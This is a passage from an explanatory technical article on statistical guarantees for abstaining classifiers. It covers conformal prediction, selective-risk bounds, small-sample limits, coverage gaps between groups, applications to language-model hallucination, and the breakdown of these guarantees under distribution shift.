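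The theorem allows this because it limits the share of misses among all patients but doesn't restrict which patients they fall on. In the worst case, they all fall on patients with a single label, and selective risk is α divided by the answer rate, here 0.10/0.20, or 50%. To keep selective risk to 2% at the same answer rate, the hospital would need 99.6% coverage. Raising coverage makes the sets larger, though, so fewer would have a single label and the required coverage would rise again.

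This example is deliberately extreme. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the version described above tends to cover hard groups too rarely and easy groups too often, so a real system's single labels may well be right more than 90% of the time. Their accuracy depends on the model and the population, so the hospital would have to measure it. Once the hospital measures the error rate among answered cases, it can put a limit on that rate directly.

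### Bounding selective risk

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) introduced a guarantee of this kind for deep networks. The user supplies a trained classifier, a confidence score, a limit on selective risk and a tolerated chance of failure. The algorithm tests confidence thresholds on labelled cases and uses the errors at each threshold to compute how high the true selective risk could plausibly be.

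Suppose a threshold answers 300 of the calibration cases and gets 6 of them wrong. The observed selective risk is 2%, but the true figure could easily be higher. A system with a true risk of 3% would make six or fewer errors in 300 answers about one time in five. The exact 95% upper bound is the risk *b* at which so few errors would occur only 5% of the time:

P(6 or fewer errors in 300 answers, if the true risk is *b*) = 0.05, which gives *b* ≈ 3.9%.

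The developer can therefore promise a selective risk below 4%, but not below 3%. The "95%" describes the procedure, meaning that at most 5% of the calibration sets the developer might have drawn would have given a bound below the true risk.

The bound depends a good deal on the choice of formula. Hoeffding's inequality, a popular shortcut, adds √(ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 300)), or 7.1 percentage points, to the observed rate, giving a bound of 9.1% instead of 3.9%. Both bounds are valid, but Hoeffding's is looser because it doesn't account for error rates near zero varying less from sample to sample than error rates near one half.

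The 3.9% bound holds if the developer picked the threshold before seeing the results. In practice, developers try many thresholds and keep the one that lets the system answer the most cases within the error limit, which favours thresholds whose error rates were low by chance. If 20 independent tests each have a 5% chance of passing a threshold that should fail, the chance of at least one such mistake is 64%. Tests on the same cases are not independent, so the real chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the tolerated chance of a mistake by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each has to pass at 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which raises the bound for 6 errors in 300 from 3.9% to about 5.5%, so the same data no longer support a 4% guarantee.

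Geifman and El-Yaniv use a binary search to limit the number of thresholds tested, which takes only 13 steps for 5,000 cases. But selective risk does not always fall as the threshold gets stricter. In the ten-case table it was 14% at seven answers, 20% at five and 25% at four. With a limit of 15%, a binary search might start at five answers, where the risk is 20%, move to stricter thresholds and end at three answers without trying seven. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) object in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* that for this reason the search may not find a threshold that meets the limit. The algorithm reports the bound it reached, so a user can see when that has happened.

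Angelopoulos and Bates describe fixed-sequence testing, which avoids dividing the 5% error allowance among the thresholds. The developer orders the thresholds before looking at the labels, tests them starting with strict ones, and stops at the first whose bound exceeds the limit. To accept any threshold whose true risk is too high, the procedure must first accept the earliest such threshold in the order. The chance of this is at most 5%, however many thresholds follow. The order cannot begin with the very strictest thresholds, because they answer too few cases to show that the risk is below the limit. With ten answers and no errors, the exact 95% upper bound on the error rate is still 26%. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) advises comparing systems at moderate answer rates for the same reason.

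With plenty of labelled images, a system can meet a strict error limit and still answer most cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv started from a network that was wrong on about 6.5% of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They asked for a selective risk of at most 1% with 99.9% confidence. The system answered 79% of the test images and was wrong on 0.9% of those. On harder tasks, even with a looser limit of 2%, the answer rate fell to 21% for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 23% for ImageNet. Calibration used about 5,000 images for the smaller sets and 25,000 for ImageNet, far more labelled cases than a hospital is likely to have for an uncommon disease.

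Even with a limit on selective risk, the six errors in 300 could all be in patients with the same disease. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (2026) presents a method that sets a separate error limit for each class and abstains as little as those limits permit. In its experiments, the errors in each class were close to the limits, and the method abstained considerably less than an earlier one. Like the separate thresholds of Fumera and colleagues, separate limits need labelled cases of every class.

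### What conformal risk control limits

Some mistakes are matters of degree. A program that outlines tumours in a scan may find 70% of a tumour and miss the rest. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended conformal prediction to such cases. Their method limits the average of any loss, or measure of harm, that can only fall as the system becomes more cautious. For tumours, the loss is the share of tumour pixels missed, and caution means marking more of the image. If the worst possible loss is 1, the method picks the least cautious setting for which

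(sum of the losses on the *n* calibration cases + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 counts the new case as having the worst possible loss. With a 10% limit and 1,000 calibration images of growths in the gut, the method missed an average of 9.87% of pixels over 1,000 random splits of the data. When the loss is whether a prediction set misses the truth, the method becomes split conformal prediction.

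Selective risk doesn't fit this scheme, because it can rise as the system abstains more often, as it did in the ten-case table. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when a loss can rise in this way, the method's average loss can be close to the worst possible, whatever limit the user set.

The method can limit wrong answers as a share of all queries, including those the system declined. That share never rises as the threshold gets stricter, because withholding an answer never creates a new error. But the error rate among the answers the system does give can be much higher. If the system answers 20% of queries and wrong answers make up at most 2% of all queries, up to 10% of its answers may be wrong. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) accordingly lists standard conformal risk control as non-selective, and aims to certify the error rate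 among answers and the answer rate together.

Researchers have tried to extend the method to selective risk. The first step is to turn selective risk into a loss for each case, as *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) does. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and α for an abstention. Selective risk is at most α exactly when the average loss is at most α. Chow's rule uses the same losses when *d* is set to α. The difficulty is that withholding a right answer raises the loss from 0 to α.

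*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a general repair, which is to assign every case the highest loss it would have at the current threshold or any stricter one. This repair fails for selective risk. Each right answer would be withheld at some stricter threshold, so right answers also get a loss of α, and a single wrong answer pushes the average over the limit. Even with no wrong answers, the allowance for the new case pushes it over. A second repair smooths the average loss instead of the individual losses. It is less conservative, but its guarantee holds only as the amount of data approaches infinity.

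Angelopoulos instead considers how much the result depends on any one calibration case. If removing a case barely changes the outcome, the error rate can exceed its limit only slightly, and the developer can compensate by aiming for a slightly lower error rate. In a test with 1,000 ImageNet calibration images and a target accuracy of 90%, the estimated correction was 0.6 percentage points. Accuracy among answered images was slightly under 90% without the correction and slightly over with it. An approach in the style of Geifman and El-Yaniv answered fewer images because it guarantees that most individual calibration sets will give a safe threshold. Angelopoulos's guarantee is an average over calibration sets, so a safe one can offset an unsafe one. The size of the correction is an estimate without a proof. It is small when confidence ranks the cases well, and it grows when the error rate stays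 near the limit over a wide range of thresholds, because adding or removing one case can then move the chosen threshold a lot.

### The same methods on language models

None of these methods uses the model's internals, so researchers could apply them to language models once they had a confidence score and a way to mark answers right or wrong. Both are harder to get for free text than for a list of diagnoses.

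Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues measured confidence by how well a model's repeated answers agreed. Gemini Pro, a Google model, answered each question once and then ten more times with randomness. It then judged how many of the ten answers agreed with the first, and the system abstained if too few did. Conformal risk control set the required number, so the guarantee applied to wrong answers as a share of all questions. The method kept that share within its limit on TriviaQA, which consists of trivia questions, and on Temporal Sequences, which asks about the timing of events. On Temporal Sequences, where answers can be long, it abstained much less than a system that used the probability of the answer's text as its confidence. Agreement can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, as the researchers acknowledge, but calibration accounts for such mistakes because they count as errors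 among the labelled questions.

Marking the answers also introduced errors. On 100 answers from Temporal Sequences, a standard measure of word overlap disagreed with a human reader 45 times. When the model was instead asked to compare each answer with the reference, it wrongly accepted 4. The researchers calculated that error rates measured this way could understate the true rate by up to 5 percentage points, which is a large gap if the limit is 5%. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) proposes setting the thresholds for abstaining and for marking together, using a single calibration set.

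A long answer can be partly right, and withholding all of it also withholds the correct claims. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, had GPT-4 split its answers into separate claims and removed the least certain ones. For each calibration question, they found the lowest certainty threshold that left only true claims, both at that threshold and at every higher one. These thresholds serve as the scores in split conformal prediction, and the same rank argument applies. If the developer uses the threshold at rank ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, a new answer will contain no false claims with a probability of at least 1 − α. The share of answers with no false claims rose from 30% to 80% on short biographies, from 78% to 93% on factual questions, and from 75% to 95% on mathematics problems, and the method kept most of the claims.

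However, an answer counts as correct even if the system has removed every claim from it, so there is again a gap between coverage and selective risk. If 80% of answers contain no false claim but half of all answers are empty, then 40% of the non-empty answers contain a false claim. Judging claims one at a time also suits biographies better than proofs. If the system deletes the third step of an argument, the fourth may still be true but no longer follow from anything. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore adapts the method to reasoning.

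In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (July 2026), Dong and Shinnou applied bounds on selective risk itself. They tested seven older open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning. Each model answered every question ten times, and the confidence score measured how much the answers differed in meaning. They set limits on selective risk from 5% to 25% and repeated each experiment on 100 random splits of the questions, using half for calibration and half for testing. The table shows results for six of the models on CommonsenseQA, using the exact bound.

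| Model | Error rate when answering everything | Answer rate, 5% limit | Splits with no usable threshold, 5% limit | Answer rate, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 66.1% | 0 | 86.5% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 18.2% | 65.5% | 0 | 83.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 57.2% | 0 | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 23.9% | 17.6% | 34 | 62.3% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 39.1% | 0 | 60.8% |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 4.1% | 86 | 13.2% |

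The seventh model, Vicuna-7B, was wrong on 41.0% of the questions and never met the 5% limit. On TriviaQA, where all seven models made fewer errors, answer rates at the 10% limit ranged from 52% to nearly 100%. The looser Hoeffding bound did much worse when the limit was tight. At 5% on TriviaQA, it found no threshold in any split for six of the seven models, including Qwen2.5-14B. With the exact bound, Qwen2.5-14B always had a threshold and answered 62% of the questions.

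Average error rates on the test questions stayed under the limit almost everywhere, except in some cases where the method rarely found a threshold. With Vicuna-13B at the 5% limit, the method found one in only 14 splits, and the model's errors in those splits averaged 5.5%. This may be partly because the experiments don't follow the theorem, which requires a list of thresholds fixed in advance and a correction for the number of thresholds. Dong and Shinnou drop the correction in the experiments, citing fixed-sequence testing as the justification. But the proof for fixed-sequence testing depends on stopping at the first failure, and their published algorithm instead tries every confidence value in the calibration set and keeps the loosest one that passes.

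Even with the correction, the theorem would allow such results. It limits the chance that the method returns an unsafe threshold, so a calibration set that yields no threshold counts as a success. If only 14 calibration sets in 100 yield a threshold, 5 of those 14 thresholds can be unsafe without breaking a 95% guarantee. A developer who barely manages to certify a system, perhaps after several attempts with new calibration sets, therefore has more reason to doubt the certificate than the 95% figure implies.

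### Why a valid bound can leave few answers

Bounds on selective risk hold for any confidence score, but the score determines how many queries the system can answer. Suppose two models each get 200 of 1,000 calibration cases wrong. The first model's confidence is informative, and its 600 most confident answers include only 10 errors. The observed risk is 1.7%, with an exact upper bound of about 2.8%, so a developer who had fixed this threshold in advance could promise a risk of at most 3% while answering 60% of queries. The second model's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. There are about 120 errors in its 600 most confident answers and about 20 in its 100 most confident, and no threshold brings the risk close to 3%. The method correctly certifies no threshold, so the system never answers.

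The same thing happens in less extreme form with real models. LLaMA-3.1-8B made more errors on CommonsenseQA than Qwen2.5-3B did, but at the 5% limit it answered more than twice as many questions, and the procedure always found a threshold for it. At the 10% limit, the two models answered nearly the same number. LLaMA's most confident answers were evidently more dependable than Qwen's.

Geifman and El-Yaniv saw the effect within a single network. They ranked its ImageNet answers in two ways, by the probability of the top class and by how much the output varied when they randomly switched off parts of the network. When the network answered 60% of cases, the error rate was 10% under the first ranking and more than 20% under the second. A user with a limit of 10% would therefore have got far fewer answers under the second ranking, although the network and its answers were the same. More labelled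 cases would not have closed that gap, because they only bring the upper bound down towards the observed error rate, which was already over the limit under the second ranking.

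## What is left of a guarantee when labelled cases are few?

The hospital with 19 calibration patients can promise 90% coverage only on average over possible calibration sets. The threshold it computes from its own 19 patients has a fixed true coverage that nobody knows. There is about a one in five chance that this coverage is below 85%, and about a one in twelve chance that it is below 80%.

### How far one calibration set can stray

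These chances can be calculated by assuming that the scores are continuous, so that no two tie, and that the cases are independent draws from one population. Each calibration score has a percentile in that population. However good or bad the model is, these percentiles are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%, and the coverage is the percentile of the threshold *q*. With ten calibration patients and a 90% target, the rank is ⌈11 × 0.9⌉ = 10, so *q* is the highest of the ten scores. Coverage is below 85% only if all ten percentiles are below 85%, which has a probability of 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%.

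In general, if *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ is the rank of the threshold among *n* calibration scores, then

coverage ~ Beta(*k*, *n* + 1 − *k*).

The Beta distribution describes quantities between 0 and 1. Its mean here is *k*/(*n* + 1), which is the standard guarantee. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that this guarantee controls only the mean, while the lower tail determines how often a hospital draws a bad calibration set. For a 90% target, the formula gives the following figures.

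| Calibration cases | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3 points | 20% |
| 20 | 6.3 points | 18% |
| 50 | 4.1 points | 11% |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 6% |
| 200 | 2.1 points | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | under 0.01% |

Halving the spread in coverage takes about four times as many labelled cases. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 cases for most purposes, which typically keeps coverage between 88% and 92% when the target is 90%.

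Few medical datasets can spare many labelled cases for calibration. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) argues that conformal prediction's usual selling point, that it works with calibration sets of any size, misleads clinicians. To get 90% coverage on average, a clinic would have to recalibrate on fresh labelled patients before each round of predictions. Real clinics calibrate once, or rarely, and then use the same threshold on many patients. The researchers trained a model to recognise nine types of tissue in images of the colon and calibrated it many times. With ten images per calibration set, 19% of the sets gave coverage below 85%, almost exactly as theory predicts. The shortfall disappeared only with 200 images per set.

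The experiment confirms the theorem, so the criticism is of how people interpret it. The average is useful to a regulator who oversees hundreds of clinics, each calibrated on its own ten patients, because coverage across all of them would be about 91%. But a patient attends only one of those clinics, where coverage may be lower. Kladny and colleagues say that their argument does not generally apply to methods whose guarantee already holds for most individual calibration sets. Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound on selective risk is a guarantee of this type.

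### The price of allowing for a bad draw

Conformal prediction can give such a guarantee too. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that with a tolerated chance δ of drawing a bad calibration set, coverage is at least

1 − α − √(ln(1/δ) / (2*n*)).

With 100 cases, a 90% target and δ = 5%, the last term is 12 percentage points, so the guaranteed coverage drops to 78%. This formula relies on Hoeffding's inequality and is looser than necessary. Vovk also gives an exact version, equivalent to calculating the bound from the Beta distribution, which guarantees nearly 85%. That is still a meaningful guarantee from 100 cases, although Kladny and colleagues consider such guarantees useful only for very large calibration sets.

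*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for surrogate models, which replace slow engineering simulations with fast approximations. In aircraft design, the data for a particular region of the aircraft may be very sparse. The user chooses a minimum coverage and a confidence level, and the method picks a rank high enough that the share of calibration sets reaching the minimum is at least the confidence level. Without this correction, 46% of calibration sets with 100 cases give less than 90% coverage, and 10% give less than 86%. To be 95% confident of at least 90% coverage, the developer has to use the 96th lowest score instead of the 91st.

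Average coverage then rises to about 95%, and the intervals get wider. In simulations with errors drawn from a bell curve, they were about a fifth wider with 100 cases and about 5% wider with 1,000. Errors with a heavier tail would widen the intervals more, because the highest scores would lie further apart. A user who finds the intervals too wide can accept a lower minimum coverage or less confidence.

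With 29 cases, the method must use the highest score, and the intervals are about a third wider than the standard ones. With 28, even the highest score is too low, because the chance that all 28 scores fall below the 90th percentile is 0.9²⁸, or 5.2%, which is above the 5% limit. The hospital with 19 patients can be 95% confident of only 85% coverage, even if it uses its highest score.

### The smallest samples that can certify anything

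The standard guarantee also has a minimum sample size. With ten calibration cases and a 95% target, the threshold should be the score ranked ⌈11 × 0.95⌉ = 11th, but there are only ten scores. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, follow the usual convention of setting the threshold to infinity. The prediction interval then covers every possible value, or the prediction set lists every diagnosis. The guarantee still holds because such a set always contains the truth, but a doctor learns nothing from it. A finite threshold requires at least 9 calibration cases for a 90% target, 19 for a 95% target, and 99 for a 99% target.

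Certifying selective risk requires larger samples. Suppose a developer wants to certify, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of a system's answers are wrong. If the true error rate were 1%, the probability of *n* answers without an error would be 0.99ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at *n* = 299, so the developer needs 299 answered cases without a mistake. If there is one mistake, the number rises to 473. Cases on which the system abstains don't count, so a system that answers half of its queries needs about 600 labelled cases to reach 299 answers. A system whose true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, would pass the 299-answer test only 22% of the time. A limit of 5% requires only 59 error-free answers, and a limit of 10% requires 29.

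*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) shows this minimum in practice. The experiment set thresholds for when Llama-3.1-8B would answer multiple-choice science questions, with a 10% limit on selective risk and 95% confidence. With 25 labelled questions the model never answered, because even 25 correct answers would not have been enough to establish that limit. Its average answer rate was 28% with 50 questions, 56% with 100, 68% with 250 and 70% with 500. Beyond a few hundred questions, the quality of the model's confidence estimates mattered more than the number of labels. A 1% limit would have required roughly ten times as many labelled questions before the model could answer any.

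### Common conditions can hide rare ones

A hospital with 1,000 calibration patients can promise close to 90% coverage overall. But if one patient in a hundred has a particular disease, only about ten of the 1,000 have it, and they barely affect the threshold.

In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) trained five networks to recognise seven skin conditions and calibrated each on ten random sets of 500 images. Overall coverage met its target, but coverage was above the target for nevi (ordinary moles) and below it for each of the other six conditions, including those a doctor would most want to catch, such as melanoma.

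Uneven coverage also makes the overall figure depend on the mix of patients. Suppose 80% of patients have moles, with 95% coverage, and the rest have other conditions, with 70% coverage. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. At a specialist clinic where only half the patients have moles, it falls to 82.5%, although coverage for each condition is unchanged. When Mehrtens and colleagues resampled images of lymph node tissue to change the proportion with tumours, coverage no longer met its target, even though the images came from the same source. If a clinic knows its future mix of patients, it can reweight the calibration set to match.

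The more direct remedy is to calibrate each group separately. Vovk gives the example of a system with a 5% error rate that is wrong for 10% of men and no women, and proves that with separate calibration the standard guarantee holds within each group. For groups known in advance, such as age bands, each patient gets their own group's threshold. Calibration by disease works differently, because the disease is what the system has to predict. The system checks each possible diagnosis against the threshold for that diagnosis and includes it in the set if it passes.

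This works badly for very rare diseases. If a disease has fewer than nine calibration cases and the target is 90%, its threshold is infinite, so it appears in every patient's prediction set. A system that answers only when the set contains a single diagnosis could then never diagnose anything else. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) describes a compromise in which diseases with similar score patterns share a threshold. But a disease with too few cases to match to any cluster gets the threshold for all patients, which had already failed for that disease.

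Mehrtens and colleagues add that separate calibration needs labelled cases for every combination of disease and patient group that matters. A hospital with that many might do better to train the model on them. In their tests of selective risk bounds, the accuracy they could guarantee rose at first as the system abstained more often, then fell because too few answered cases were left to support a tight bound. On the tissue images, they could guarantee higher accuracy with 10,000 calibration images than with 1,000.

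### Why no method can promise coverage for every patient

A patient belongs to many groups at once, and would most like a guarantee for people exactly like her. Vovk, and later Barber and colleagues in a survey of the problem, explain why no useful method can offer one without further assumptions. If the inputs include a continuous measurement, such as an exact blood level, no calibration patient matches the new one exactly, so the data can't rule out that patients with her exact values respond unusually. A guarantee made without further assumptions must allow for every such possibility.

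For a numerical prediction, the interval then has infinite expected length. For a diagnosis with a 90% target, each possible diagnosis has to appear in the set at least 90% of the time. With ten possible diagnoses, the sets would contain at least nine on average, which is no better than a model with random scores could do. The result does not apply to inputs that recur exactly. For example, a form with three yes-or-no questions has only eight possible combinations of answers, and a hospital could calibrate separately on each.

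Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could meet a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. An easy way to meet it is to provide 99.5% coverage overall, because even if all the misses fall in one such group, that group's miss rate is at most 5%. But 99.5% coverage requires very wide intervals and at least 199 calibration cases. For groups as small as 1% of patients, the same approach needs 99.95% coverage and at least 1,999 cases. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better, because "every group" includes arbitrary collections of patients who have nothing in common.

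A hospital has two options. It can name the groups it cares about in advance, or restrict them to a simple family, such as patients within a certain distance of one another. Barber and colleagues show that the intervals can then be narrower, by an amount that depends on how complex the family is. The hospital can instead assume that similar patients have similar outcomes, the kind of assumption that failed for the chemist's compound at 5.5. If the assumption holds, coverage for individual patients can approach the target as data accumulate.

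### When abstaining widens the gap between groups

A model can also meet a limit on selective risk while making many errors on one group. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found on five datasets of photographs, text and chest X-rays that a stricter threshold did not help such groups most, even though they had the most errors to remove.

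In the X-rays, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, and those patients may not yet have been diagnosed or treated. The model is often confident about these mistakes, so abstaining on uncertain cases doesn't remove them. Abstaining may remove more right answers than wrong ones. If a model is right about 60 of 100 such patients and a threshold withholds 20 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, accuracy falls from 60% to 57% (40 of 70).

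As the models abstained more, accuracy in the worst group fell steadily in one of the five datasets. In three, including the X-rays, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others. In the fifth, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group, but from 77% to 95% in the next-worst. When Jones and colleagues trained models to be about equally accurate on all groups before abstaining, abstention helped every group. This training requires knowing which group each training case belongs to.

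Later studies found similar gaps with other models. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), a system for predicting people's incomes that abstained when uncertain still had false-negative rates that differed by 40 percentage points between white men and Black women. A version that also withheld predictions it flagged as potentially unfair halved the gap.

Groups can also differ in how often they get an answer. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested three models that classify pictures by matching them to text descriptions. On photographs of birds placed against land or water backgrounds, they set a single threshold meant to answer 80% of cases. The least-answered group had an answer rate 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall rate, partly because the background affected the confidence score. A different score cut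 the gap to between 4 and 6 points but raised the error rate among the answers by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On a second dataset, of objects in six kinds of setting, the same change raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points. A developer would therefore need labelled cases from each group to find out whether the new score helps or harms, and small groups have few such cases.

### Borrowing from related groups

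Several recent methods try to make up for a shortage of cases in one group by using cases from others. Salem and colleagues arrange groups in a hierarchy, for example all questions, then subjects, then difficulty levels within each subject. Each group with at least 30 calibration cases can have its own threshold, and a correction for the number of groups allows all the limits to hold at once. The system tries the most specific group's threshold first. If that group has no certified threshold, or the case fails it, the system tries the next larger group.

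The test used 1,172 science questions, half of them for calibration, with a 10% limit on selective risk. The hierarchy had three levels of difficulty.

| Model | Answer rate, one threshold | Selective risk, one threshold | Answer rate, hierarchy | Selective risk, hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 85% | 7.0% | 48% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 6.7% | 48% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29% | 5.4% | 8% | 2.5% |

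Over 500 random splits of the questions, the hierarchy never exceeded the limit for Qwen or Llama. The single threshold exceeded it in 9% to 11% of splits, more than the 5% tolerated. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set, but the exact bound already allows for sample size. It more likely happened because the procedure tries 100 thresholds without correcting for the number, and because the test questions add some noise. The hierarchy's error rates of about 2%, when 10% was allowed, suggest that it withheld many answers it could safely have given.

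Using a separate threshold for each difficulty level was more clearly worthwhile when the mix of questions changed. When hard questions rose from a third of the total to half, a single threshold broke the limit for Qwen in 47% of splits, while separate thresholds never did. The researchers had defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which could have exaggerated the difference. When they used another model's confidence instead, a single threshold broke the limit in 31% of splits and separate thresholds did in 2%.

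These groups were levels of difficulty with plenty of questions in each, so the experiment provides little evidence about rare diseases. The method also gives a small group the threshold of a larger group instead of pooling evidence from related groups. The guarantee then applies to the larger group, where errors can still be concentrated among the small group's few cases.

Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, share evidence between groups. Their method learns a few typical patterns of scores and treats each patient as a blend of them, so for a patient from a small group it can use evidence from others for whom the model is wrong in similar ways. They report smaller coverage gaps between groups than earlier methods, with prediction sets of similar or smaller size. The standard overall guarantee still holds, but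 coverage within a group depends on how well the learned patterns fit that group, which is hardest to check when the group is small.

Borrowing data from other groups has its own minimum sample size. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses such data to make predictions for a new group, such as a hospital that has just started using a system. An earlier method for this problem in effect counts each group as one case. With *K* groups for calibration, it takes the score at level (1 − α)(1 + 1/*K*). For a 90% target and eight hospitals, that level is 101%, so the interval is infinite however many patients each hospital has. A finite interval requires at least nine hospitals, just as a single hospital needs at least nine patients. The 2026 method also uses the first few labelled patients from the new hospital.

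## What happens to abstention when conditions change after calibration?

A hospital that calibrates a system assumes that the next patient will be statistically like those in the calibration set, whether that set contains nine patients or nine thousand. This often stops being true in use, because laboratories replace instruments, sensors age, and hospitals buy systems that other hospitals built. A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system handles in use and those used to train and calibrate it. In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and answer stays the same. This happens when a transplant clinic begins to treat more elderly patients, provided that the drug behaves in them as it did in the few elderly patients the clinic treated before. In a conditional shift, the relation itself changes. If the laboratory buys an analyser that reads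 20% too high, the same measured blood level calls for a different dose.

### Three degrees of shift

The most direct evidence on whether prediction intervals stay reliable when conditions change comes from engineering. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods on seven public datasets. Each method predicts a number and gives an interval that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The methods included Gaussian processes, ensembles of neural networks, several models built from decision trees, and four kinds of conformal prediction.

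The researchers tested every method under three conditions. In the first, they split the data at random, so the test cases were like the calibration cases. In the second, which they call soft shift, the new cases were skewed towards one end of some physical variable, such as outdoor temperature, but the old cases still covered the whole range. In the third, hard shift, the new cases came from conditions that were rare or absent in the old data. In five datasets, the models had to extrapolate. For example, models trained on concrete up to 28 days old had to predict the strength of older concrete, and models trained on a power plant's cooler hours had to predict its output in the hottest quarter. In the other two datasets, jet engines developed a fault that was absent from the training data, and an air-quality sensor calibrated between March and November was used through the winter.

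The table gives average coverage for five of the methods. Its last column gives the width of the intervals under hard shift as a share of the full range of the quantity being predicted.

| Method | Coverage, random split | Coverage, soft shift | Coverage, hard shift | Interval width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (NGBoost) | 88% | 81% | 40% | 15% |
| Split conformal prediction | 96% | 89% | 48% | 22% |
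| Ensemble of neural networks | 96% | 91% | 60% | 41% |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% | 56% |
| Conformal prediction on a Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% | 67% |

With a random split, all four conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of cases on every dataset, as expected in theory. Under hard shift, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 of 12 methods that must always return an interval rather than abstain. Soft shift lowered average coverage less, but most methods covered 5 to 10 percentage points less in their worst subgroup than overall. On three of the datasets, the subgroups were bands of the shift variable, so low coverage there meant that the intervals were failing as cases moved away from the old data.

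Seven datasets are too few to estimate a typical failure rate, and three of them came from simulators. Coverage also varied widely. Across the 11 methods, it averaged 46% under extrapolation, with individual results from 0% to 100%, and 81% on the engine and air-quality data. No method was consistently best, so an engineer could not have avoided the problem by picking the right one.

Coverage can also fall when conditions have not changed, if the developer calibrates on the wrong cases. When Lawal and colleagues split each engine's readings between the training data and the calibration set, split conformal prediction covered 90% of readings from new engines instead of 96%, and coverage in the worst band of remaining engine life fell from 90% to 78%. A model predicts more accurately for engines in its training data, so its errors on the calibration set were smaller than its errors on new engines,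 and the intervals came out too narrow. The same would happen to a hospital that calibrated on repeat visits by its training patients.

### Why the intervals failed

Lawal and colleagues traced the failures under hard shift to three mechanisms. The first affects models built from decision trees. A tree divides the range of each input at a series of cut points and gives one prediction for everything beyond the last. In the data on buildings, those with more glass need more heating, and the training buildings had glazing ratios of up to 25%. For a ratio of 40%, two of the tree-based methods still predicted 22.8 kWh per square metre, the value learned at 25%, while the true average was 25.4. Their intervals did not move either, and the tree-based methods' intervals contained the true value in only 2% to 4% of cases. Conformal calibration could not fix this because it had measured the models'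 errors only where the trees were right.

Gaussian processes fail differently. Their intervals do widen far from the data, but how much depends on the kernel, the formula for how quickly similarity fades with distance. On data from a ship's gas turbine, one kernel gave intervals twice as wide as the whole range of possible values. These always contained the true value but were too wide to be useful. Switching to a different family of kernels cut the coverage of the conformal version from 100% to 54%. On the buildings data, the same kind of switch raised it from 25% to 72%.

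The ensemble of neural networks failed in the most useful way. Its members disagreed more when their average was further from the truth (the median rank correlation between interval width and error was 0.65), but not by enough, so the intervals contained the true value in only 60% of cases. An abstaining system could still withhold the predictions with the widest intervals, which would tend to remove the largest errors. But it would need a cut-off for width. Lawal and colleagues did not test whether a cut-off chosen on old data would work in the new conditions, and nobody knows whether it would.

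Developers usually choose such settings by testing them on held-back training data and keeping whatever works best. This improved the intervals for new cases of the old kind and for cases under soft shift, where the tuned version beat the default 59% and 58% of the time. Under hard shift it beat the default 49% of the time, and improvement on held-back data was almost unrelated to improvement on new cases (a rank correlation of 0.04). The held-back buildings, like the rest of the training data, had no more than 25% glazing, so they could show which kernel fitted such buildings best but not which would do better at 40%.

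### Giving more weight to the relevant cases

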